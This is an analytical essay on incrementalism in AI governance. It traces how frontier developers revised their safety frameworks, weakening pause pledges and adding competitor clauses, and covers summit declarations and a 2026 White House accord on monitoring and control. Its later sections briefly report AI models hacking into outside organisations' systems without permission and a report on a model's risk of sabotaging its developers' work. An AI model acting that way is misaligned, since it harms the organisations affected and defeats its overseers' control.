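# Muddling through as the de facto AI strategy of governments and leading developers

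## What muddling through means, and how to read a strategy from a record

Muddling through, or incrementalism, means making policy by small changes to what already exists and judging each change by its results, without first settling on a final goal or a full plan. The phrase fits, at least on the surface, much of what governments and the leading artificial intelligence companies have done since 2023. They have made voluntary pledges, released successively stronger models, signed summit declarations and passed narrow laws, then soon revised or reversed a good deal of this. Nobody announced the whole sequence as a strategy for getting safely through the arrival of very capable AI. It may amount to one anyway, or it may be something different, such as a race or a series of reactions with no direction.

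The companies in question are frontier developers, firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. These firms commonly publish a safety framework, a document that states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A typical framework sets capability thresholds. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, the model has crossed a threshold, and the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt under its own rules.

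However, the developer wrote those rules and can rewrite them. A framework therefore began as a kind of voluntary public pledge, backed by little except the developer's reputation. Some American states have since turned parts of this practice into law. OpenAI's June 2026 policy blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposes a national framework that would build on those state laws.

### Lindblom's method

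The political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, described two ways an official might decide policy. In the "root" method, an official dealing with inflation would list and rank every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then compare every possible policy, including the abolition of markets and the removal of all public controls, and pick the one that scores best. Lindblom thought this was impossible for complex problems and that officials mostly use the "branch" method instead. They start from present policy and compare a few alternatives that differ from it only slightly. They need to predict only the effects of those differences, and for that they can look at what similar changes did before. Someone choosing between procedures for juvenile courts, for example, can manage without a theory of juvenile delinquency.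 Officials repeat this process, so policy is, in Lindblom's words, "made and re-made endlessly".

An official who has not fixed a goal cannot show that a policy reaches it, so Lindblom's test of a good policy was agreement on the policy itself. He gave the example of old-age insurance in the United States. Liberals may have wanted to extend it to strengthen federal welfare, and conservatives to reduce union demands for private pensions, so the two could vote together without agreeing on why. An AI declaration that every government will sign passes this test easily, but may still do nothing about a dangerous model. Lindblom acknowledged that his method has no built-in safeguard for all the values that matter, and that it can miss excellent policies merely because no earlier step pointed towards them. Half a century later, Bendor (2015) judged in *Incrementalism Dead yet Flourishing* that Lindblom's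 critique of comprehensive planning had held up well, while the evidence for his alternative was more mixed.

### Theories of victory

People who think muddling through is not good enough for AI often ask for a theory of victory, a term from warfare. The research group Convergence Analysis set out the idea for AI governance in a 2024 forum post, *AI governance needs a theory of victory*. In the group's terms, a theory of victory has an endgame, which is the end state, and a strategy, which is the path to it.

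Convergence Analysis's intended end state is "existential security", in which the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects is negligible and stays so indefinitely, or at least long enough for people to plan their future with care. The group wants the expected time before such a catastrophe to be several hundred or several thousand years. It also wants the end state to keep humanity's options open, which rules out a safe but permanent tyranny. The path to that end state has to be plausible and specify what people should do. Persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily at once is implausible, and hoping for a lucky technical barrier involves no action. The strategy should also hold up under different assumptions about how fast AI advances and how hard it is to control.

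The post discusses three candidates without choosing between them:

- an internationally enforced moratorium on AI development beyond some limit;
- a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that has the power to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI;
- "defensive acceleration", in which governments and developers push protective technologies ahead of harmful ones and keep them ahead.

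Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues use finer categories in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, describing nine high-level views of how to get through the transition to powerful AI. These views differ on matters such as how much governments get involved and how many parties develop the technology.

Muddling through has a path but, by design, no stated end. Convergence Analysis considers the defence that managing risk is a continual process in which the risk never quite disappears, but argues that this is not enough for an existential risk, because any risk that stays above a negligible level makes catastrophe all but certain in the long run. If the chance of catastrophe is a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a century without one is about 37 per cent (0.99 to the power of 100), and the chance of getting through five centuries is below 1 per cent.

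That argument assumes, though, that the yearly risk doesn't keep falling. If the risk started at 1 per cent and each year's corrections halved it, the total over all future years would be at most about 2 per cent. So a defender of muddling through can accept the arithmetic and still deny that anyone must describe the end state in advance. But the defender does need a reason to expect corrections to lower the risk faster than new models raise it.

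### Strategies that nobody planned

In ordinary speech, a strategy is a plan that somebody makes and carries out. *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, by the management scholars Mintzberg and Waters (1985), uses the word more broadly, for any consistent pattern in what an organisation does over time, whether or not anyone intended it. A strategy is deliberate to the extent that its makers intended the pattern beforehand, and emergent to the extent that the pattern formed without that intention. Most real strategies lie between the two.

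Some of the types they describe carry over to AI. In a "consensus" strategy, people settle into a common pattern by adjusting to one another, without a leader choosing it. In an "imposed" strategy, outside pressure limits an organisation's choices so much that it in effect determines the pattern. A developer that publishes a safety framework because its peers have done so is taking part in something like a consensus strategy. One that shortens its safety tests because a competitor is about to release a model looks more like an example of an imposed strategy.

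Mintzberg and Waters were writing about single organisations, which have a leadership and a boundary. The AI record comes from many governments and companies that often work against each other, so a pattern in their combined behaviour need not be anyone's strategy. Even a single government's actions amount to an emergent strategy only if they show some consistency.

The greater danger is that an observer can find a purpose in almost any record afterwards. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study centred on AI policy in North Carolina, gives a federal example. In December 2020 the US government required its agencies to keep inventories of the AI they used. A 2024 memorandum also required them to notify people, let them opt out, and offer human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the inventories, human oversight and appeal, but dropped notice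 and opting out. The same dates and documents fit three different accounts. Someone who believes in muddling through can describe trial and correction, in which the government tried several protections and kept the workable ones. A critic can call it backsliding, meaning the weakening or removal of a commitment already made. A third person might say that one administration followed another and that no further explanation is needed.

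The remedy is to decide beforehand what evidence would count against a reading. Gaikwad and colleagues offer two checks. Their "revision test" separates real changes in how institutions respond from restatements of earlier promises. They also ask whether the people who decide on a policy have any way to learn of its public consequences. Lindblom's method needs both real changes and this feedback. A rule change is evidence of muddling through in his sense if officials made it because they had seen what the old rule did. Changes made without looking at those effects can be small and frequent without being corrections.

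### Four readings of the record

On the muddling reading, the small moves that governments and developers make add up to a workable method of learning. Caleb Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026) describes success in similar terms. Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, takes his title from a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann on surviving dangerous technology. He expects a "chaotic, iterative process" in which institutions try to decide better as the facts change. He is not confident that things are on the right track, and he distinguishes capable institutions from "staid and incrementalist" ones because he thinks the evidence may soon call for measures that would seem radical today.

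On the racing reading, the parties aim to reach advanced AI before their rivals. Pledges and light rules survive as long as they do not slow anyone down much. Convergence Analysis compares AI to nuclear weapons, in that whoever controls the technology may gain a decisive advantage over those who do not, which gives each side a reason to hurry.

A more generous reading is that governments are deliberately waiting, holding back from heavy regulation because they do not yet know what to regulate and intending to act when they do. Charlie Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, argues with Christoph Winter for a version of this strategy called "radical optionality", in which governments avoid over-regulating in the short term while building the capacity to act well later. A record of holding back fits their advice only if the government has also been building that capacity.

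To read a record as drift is to conclude that there is no strategy behind it. John Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, describes recent federal decisions on frontier models as "vibe policymaking", meaning deal-by-deal reactions with no clear standard, public explanation or predictable process. Drift also occurs outside AI. *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, an older study of the US budget, describes a process that still produced policies, although Congress typically authorised spending without weighing the costs and benefits of programmes against each other or treating policy as a choice among alternatives.

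These readings can be true of different parties at the same time. A company may be racing while the government that oversees it drifts.

### What incremental adjustment needs

Lindblom gave four reasons why a policymaker who moves in small steps avoids "serious lasting mistakes". The policymaker learns something about the next step from earlier ones. No step requires predictions beyond anyone's knowledge, because no step is final. Each new step is a test of the forecast behind the last. The policymaker can often correct an error fairly quickly. These reasons are sound when the world changes fairly little between steps, as it does for old-age insurance or the procedures of a juvenile court. With AI, a government can change its rules very slightly while the models under those rules change a great deal, so small policy steps don't guarantee small effects in the world. Whether incremental adjustment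 could bring a society through such changes safely depends on three conditions.

One is warning time, the time between the first usable sign of a danger and the point after which acting is too late. Even a smoke alarm that works perfectly is useless if it sounds when a sleeping family can no longer get down the stairs. Whether a warning is long enough depends on how long the response takes, and governments can take years to respond.

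Another is correctability, the degree to which people can undo a decision and its effects once they notice a mistake. A gardener can move a misplaced shrub next spring but can't restore a two-hundred-year-old oak after felling it. Lindblom's method suits decisions that can be corrected. Some decisions about AI seem correctable, such as the wording of a reporting rule, but others may not be, such as publishing a model that anyone can copy.

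The remaining condition is coordination, in which rival companies or states limit themselves together when none would do so alone. Every shopkeeper on a street might like to close on Sundays, but the first to close loses customers to the others, so all of them stay open until they find a way to close together. Frontier developers are in a similar position, since no single one sets the pace for the others. Lindblom's four reasons do not include coordination, perhaps because his typical official works for a government that can set the pace of its own changes.

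The conditions can partly substitute for one another. If people can fully undo a mistake, they need little warning of it. A developer with a long lead could slow down alone for a while, so it would need less cooperation from its rivals. But a shortage of coordination tends to weaken the other two conditions. A company that sees a clear warning and could still withdraw its model may decide not to because it expects a competitor to release something similar the following month. The readings also differ in how much they depend on each condition. Deliberate waiting depends even more on warning time than muddling does, because a government that has postponed its main decisions has to recognise when to make them and still have time to act.

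## What AI companies pledged in their safety frameworks, and how the pledges changed

Companies date their safety frameworks and publish most new versions, so anyone can compare versions to see what a company used to promise. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a change of wording can matter well beyond the company itself.

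In a 2024 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky called promises tied to capability thresholds "if-then commitments". The hard question is what a company will do if it reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves. Each level had its own security and release rules. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the rules.

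Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, to know when to stop. It aimed for the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could then use four times as much effective compute by the next and still be below the dangerous level.

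This was a unilateral pause pledge, a promise to stop when safeguards fall behind, whatever rivals do. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might move a model to a lower level if society's defences improved, but not because other companies' models had become just as dangerous. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and even then Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called the pledge "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy.

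Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, loosened much of the testing scheme. Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, dropped the sixfold margin, and replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) attributes these changes to its first year of experience. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, had found that testing every three months led to rushed work, and had no way to estimate the margin with confidence.

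The pause pledge changed in the same revision. If a model needed Level 3 safeguards that Anthropic could not yet supply, the company would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers rewrite their frameworks, found no mention of this change in Anthropic's changelog. Anthropic instead assured readers there that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

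Version 2.2, of May 2025, kept part of the pledge. Anthropic still promised to withdraw a model from use, or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if interim measures failed. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the required security was ready. But the new version also contained a competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer relax its safeguards or continue development because rivals have not held back. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and seriously endangered the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In its 2023 footnote, the company had ruled out similar reasoning.

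Anthropic ended its unilateral pledge in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The policy separated the steps the company expected to take regardless of what others did from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It blamed a lack of coordination, which it called a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the rest went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

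Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still commits the company to delay in two cases. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes the lead is significant. If all the competitors at or near that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their overall protection, delaying if necessary. Neither commitment covers the case that prompted the policy's rewrite, in which a careless rival is level or ahead, and there the company says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. If it goes ahead partly because its own models add little to a high industry-wide risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision,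 the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

### A threshold that moved before the company reached it

A model counts as "highly capable" under this policy if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic has rewritten that threshold several times. Version 2.2 set the top level at two years of progress in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective compute. The company estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and 35 × 35 is roughly 1,000 after rounding.

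By version 3.4, Anthropic had removed the fixed dates. Models now meet the threshold in either of two cases. In the first, overall AI capabilities are improving, or will improve, at twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. In the second, models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

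The July revision also excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are drying up. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold was meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". That seems fair, but the change made the threshold harder to cross as the company was getting near it.

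In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, in a securities filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

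The 2023 policy required Anthropic to delay any model that reached a new level before its safeguards were ready. The 2026 policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report covering a highly capable model leaves out important information. Whether Anthropic also delays the model depends largely on what it believes about its competitors.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. Version 2 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a system in either of the top two risk categories, "High" and "Critical", without comparable protections. The changelog disclosed this change but, according to Zhu, omitted a new footnote under which models derived from one below the High threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. In the beta, OpenAI had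 also promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models, but version 2 kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework three times since May 2024. Version 2.0 had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0, from September 2025, changed the comparison to "historical rates" and dropped the example of a doubling. The company said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Anthropic also dropped its fixed dates but kept the doubling, so outsiders can still argue about whether it has happened. DeepMind's version 3.0 was also the first to let the company consider how much risk its model added relative to competitors' models when deciding on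 a release.

Meta's February 2025 framework set the rule "Do not release" for any model that Meta rated high risk. In April 2026 Meta changed the rule to "Deploy with mitigations", and announced the change in those words in the changelog. The change is smaller than the labels suggest, because under the 2025 framework Meta would already work to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate. The new rule lets Meta release such a model once it has shown that its safeguards achieve that reduction. A less noticed change came in March 2025, when Meta replaced the file on its website with one that had the same version number but a narrower scope. The replacement no longer covered models that merely match the most capable ones.

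xAI published drafts of its framework in February 2025 and has revised it several times since, never with any account of what changed. In August 2025 it replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Its framework of December 2025 had a numerical condition for releasing a system, a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK. By June 2026 xAI had replaced this with a general promise to judge whether each risk was acceptable.

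### How much of the change the companies announced

To measure how visible these changes are, Zhu collected every public version that could still be found of twelve developers' frameworks and compared successive versions from seven of them. Zhu traced 710 individual commitments, such as promises to test for a given danger or to tell a government the result, across twelve pairs of versions. Each commitment was recorded as unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved to another document, or new. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected the commitment's scope or threshold, who must act, how firmly the company binds itself, what it discloses, or what follows from a result. Changing "will" to "may" is material, for example, but renumbering a section is not.

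Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the company's own account of the revision, without reading the two texts. A change is announced if that reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. If the account doesn't point to the change at all, it is silent. The silent revision rate comes in two forms:

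- strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Microsoft's 2026 revision of its safety framework was small, with 21 material changes. The company announced 3 of them, partly announced 5 and did not announce the other 13. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is therefore 86 per cent, and the lenient rate, which counts only the 13, is 62 per cent. Under one of the partly announced changes, Microsoft would discuss improving its framework every twelve months instead of every six. In the changelog, Microsoft described this only as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

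| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
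| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | no account | no account |

Across the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, 64 per cent of material changes were silent on the strict test and 30 per cent on the lenient one. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and explained why the company was loosening its unilateral commitments, but 58 of the 86 changes were still silent on the strict test. One of those 58 ended a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. The only entry on that list in version 2.2 was cyber operations. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing every edit for many of its smaller revisions, so Zhu left those revisions out of the pooled rates.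 It did not publish one for 3.0, its largest revision.

Of the changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the share falls to 48 per cent (230 of 479). That probably understates the weakening, since a new promise to publish a report doesn't make up for a lost promise to stop. But the 75 per cent figure alone is misleading, because the companies also added many commitments.

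Weakenings were also more often silent than strengthenings, at 70 per cent against 52 per cent on the strict test, but the rates were close on the lenient test, at 33 and 30 per cent. Companies seem to have mentioned the general area of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but to have been vaguer about the direction of the change. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive and notes that the people who write changelogs may simply be more enthusiastic about the new parts.

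The coding is the study's main weakness. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, helped with the first pass, and other Claude models repeated the coding as a check. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputes, and no other person coded the changes independently. Agreement was high on whether a change was material and which way it went, but much lower on whether a company had announced it. When two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments, their agreement with Zhu on this point was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Re-examining the disputed cases cut the lenient rate from 53 to 30 per cent, while the strict rate moved only from 67 to 64. The lenient rate is therefore the least reliable result, and the finding about direction is the most reliable. Zhu also has no comparison with other industries,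 so it is unclear whether 64 per cent is unusually high.

The study measures change, not quality, and a framework could weaken a little each year and still be good. But a December 2025 assessment, which Zhu considers the most thorough so far, suggests that the frameworks had little room to weaken. It scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall came from practices that at least one competitor already followed. Low scores may be natural in such a young field, but many of the commitments were too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it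 had kept its word.

### Which changes followed from evidence

Developers argue that a policy written before the evidence is in should change when the evidence arrives. Anthropic said as much in 2023, when it compared its scheme to "building the airplane while flying it" and predicted that its early guesses about higher safety levels would look little like the final version. This is very close to Lindblom's method, and it describes some of the revisions well. Anthropic ran its tests every three months, found that the work suffered, and changed the interval. It also initially treated an early ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for Level 3 safeguards, but later concluded that the ability at that level did not call for them.

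The thresholds also proved hard to apply. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that its latest model did not cross a lower threshold for automating research, but that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to be confident of this. It responded by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work. The Risk Reports that version 3.0 requires every three to six months seem to extend that practice. But the difficulty of ruling out a crossing could equally have supported a stricter policy. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

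The competitor clauses have a different origin. OpenAI's clause depends on what another developer releases, and DeepMind's comparison with competitors could favour releasing a model even if DeepMind had learned nothing new about it. Anthropic removed its unilateral pledge on the basis of a forecast about rivals. In 2023 the company had already cited the danger of a race to the bottom as a reason not to excuse its own models by pointing to others. In 2026 it drew nearly the opposite lesson, although by its own account no careful developer had yet paused and lost ground. This was not a correction in Lindblom's sense, because nobody had yet seen the old rule's effects.

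When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said that it had learned a great deal about the policy's shortcomings in more than two years, and it presented the rewrite as a move to "more realistic unilateral commitments" before its models reached the higher levels. If a company expects to break a promise, withdrawing it early is more honest than dropping it in a crisis, and the change makes the present policy easier to believe. But an unconditional pledge was supposed to be useful precisely when it became hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge because it foresaw that difficulty. Whether competitor clauses are sound depends on whether rivals can hold back together. Anthropic now places some of its hopes in common rules, and its chief executive argues for slower progress across the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

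Some changes fit neither explanation. Microsoft halved the frequency of its reviews to line up with regulation. Anthropic stopped promising to protect Level 3 models from theft by its most sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, which doesn't require stealing the model. That may well be right, but Anthropic was reasoning about the threat rather than responding to an incident. xAI gave no reasons for its revisions, so they can't count as evidence of learning, though the company may have learned something in private.

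Some parts of the frameworks got stronger. DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened in version 3.1, and so did Meta in its 2026 revision. Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and it now discloses when it has redacted a published Risk Report. It also keeps a public list of safety goals with target dates. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, it met a goal to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The goal required the method to work at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Most of Anthropic's additions concern what it will examine, publish and let others check. It mainly gave up the promise to stop, and a company can still release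 a model after publishing a frank account of its risks.

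## Summit declarations and pledges brokered by governments

While companies were writing and revising their frameworks, governments collected pledges from them and exchanged pledges with each other. None of the resulting agreements is legally binding. Governments and companies could still have learned from a series of small agreements if the signatories had looked at what each one achieved before signing the next.

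### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, made matching commitments in September, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

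The companies promised to test their models before release, with help from outsiders, for dangers such as assistance with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They would guard unreleased model weights against theft, encourage outsiders to report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. They also promised research on risks to society and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Finally, they promised to share information about dangers with one another and with governments. Under the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), they would do this by setting up or joining a forum for common standards. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, within a week of the July announcement.

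Most of the promises were much vaguer than that. O'Brien and Miller, reporting for the Associated Press, pointed out that the companies had not said who would audit their technology or hold them to account. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* added that developers already tested their models before release, and that the pledge gave no details of the testing. The companies set no deadlines. They intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Congress has not passed such a law, so the promises arguably still apply.

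The White House never published a scorecard of the companies' compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in August 2025 by Wang, Huang and two colleagues, scored all sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed marking scheme based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero.

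A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. High scores can also mislead, because a company can document its safety work well and still make bad decisions. OpenAI had the best score, but in September 2026 the New York Times reported that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that outsiders can verify.

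### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks and to meet again. No signatory accepted a limit on any model, so governments had made few commitments they could break. The summit's other results were more practical. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced models, and the governments present backed an international scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

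The most specific promises of the summit series came at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. The signatories included firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in Paris, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

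By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Mistral of France and Zhipu of China were among the eight signatories without one, and they faced no penalty. xAI met the deadline with a draft and promised a final version within three months, but missed that date. The promise to stop is harder to assess because each company can change its own thresholds.

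The AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, had a much broader subject than the earlier summits. About sixty countries and international bodies, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that covered access to the technology, jobs and energy use. The signatories noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but did not examine whether the companies had kept them. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. Britain's stated objection was nearly the opposite, that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

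At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, more than eighty countries and organisations endorsed a declaration on wider access to AI, skills, scientific use and energy efficiency. The United States and Britain were back among the signatories. A group of companies separately promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages. These aims are reasonable, but none would restrain a dangerous model, and again there was no penalty for doing nothing.

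The list of signatories grew from 29 to about 60 to more than 80 as the subject moved away from catastrophic risk. By Lindblom's test of good policy, which is agreement, the summits were improving. A broad agenda has some merit, because many governments worry more about being left without AI than about losing control of it, and it keeps them, along with both Washington and Beijing, in the talks. But each host largely chose a new subject, and only Bengio's report and the request for safety frameworks clearly carried over from one meeting to the next. New editions of the report appeared before the Paris and New Delhi summits. Britain asked companies for the frameworks before Bletchley, and at Seoul companies promised to produce them by a set date. After Paris, the summits did little more with the frameworks.

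### The White House accord of September 2026

Concern about dangerous models returned in 2026, mainly outside the summits. In June President Donald Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most capable models 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days, and that Trump delayed signing after industry pushback. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the administration reportedly finished the scheme in early August but declined to publish it. The public has no official text against which to judge the companies or the government. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to release the scheme.

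Trump did publish his next agreement with the industry. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use;
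2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether anyone fixes the problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who also checks the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The table sets these terms, as Mascellino summarises them, beside the commitments of 2023.

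| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Finding dangers | Internal and external testing before release | Monitoring during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Models that break into other systems | No separate clause | Companies should ensure that models do not do this |
| Outside scrutiny | Outsiders help to test models | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
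| Responsibility within the company | No separate clause | A checking team and a board committee |
| Sharing information | Among companies and with governments | Regular meetings of companies to set standards |
| Theft of model weights | Spending on cybersecurity and insider threats | No separate clause |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Encouragement to report them | No separate clause |
| AI-generated content | Watermarks or other labels | No separate clause |
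| Public reporting | Reports on abilities, limits and risks | No separate clause; auditors report to the board |
| Research and social benefit | Research on societal risks, AI for major social problems | No separate clause |
| Relation to law | In force until regulation covers the same issues | Lawmakers may eventually codify the measures |

The accord covers fewer subjects but has much more on who checks a company's work, the gap that O'Brien and Miller noticed in 2023. The clause on hacking also looks like a correction that companies and officials made after seeing something go wrong. Before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

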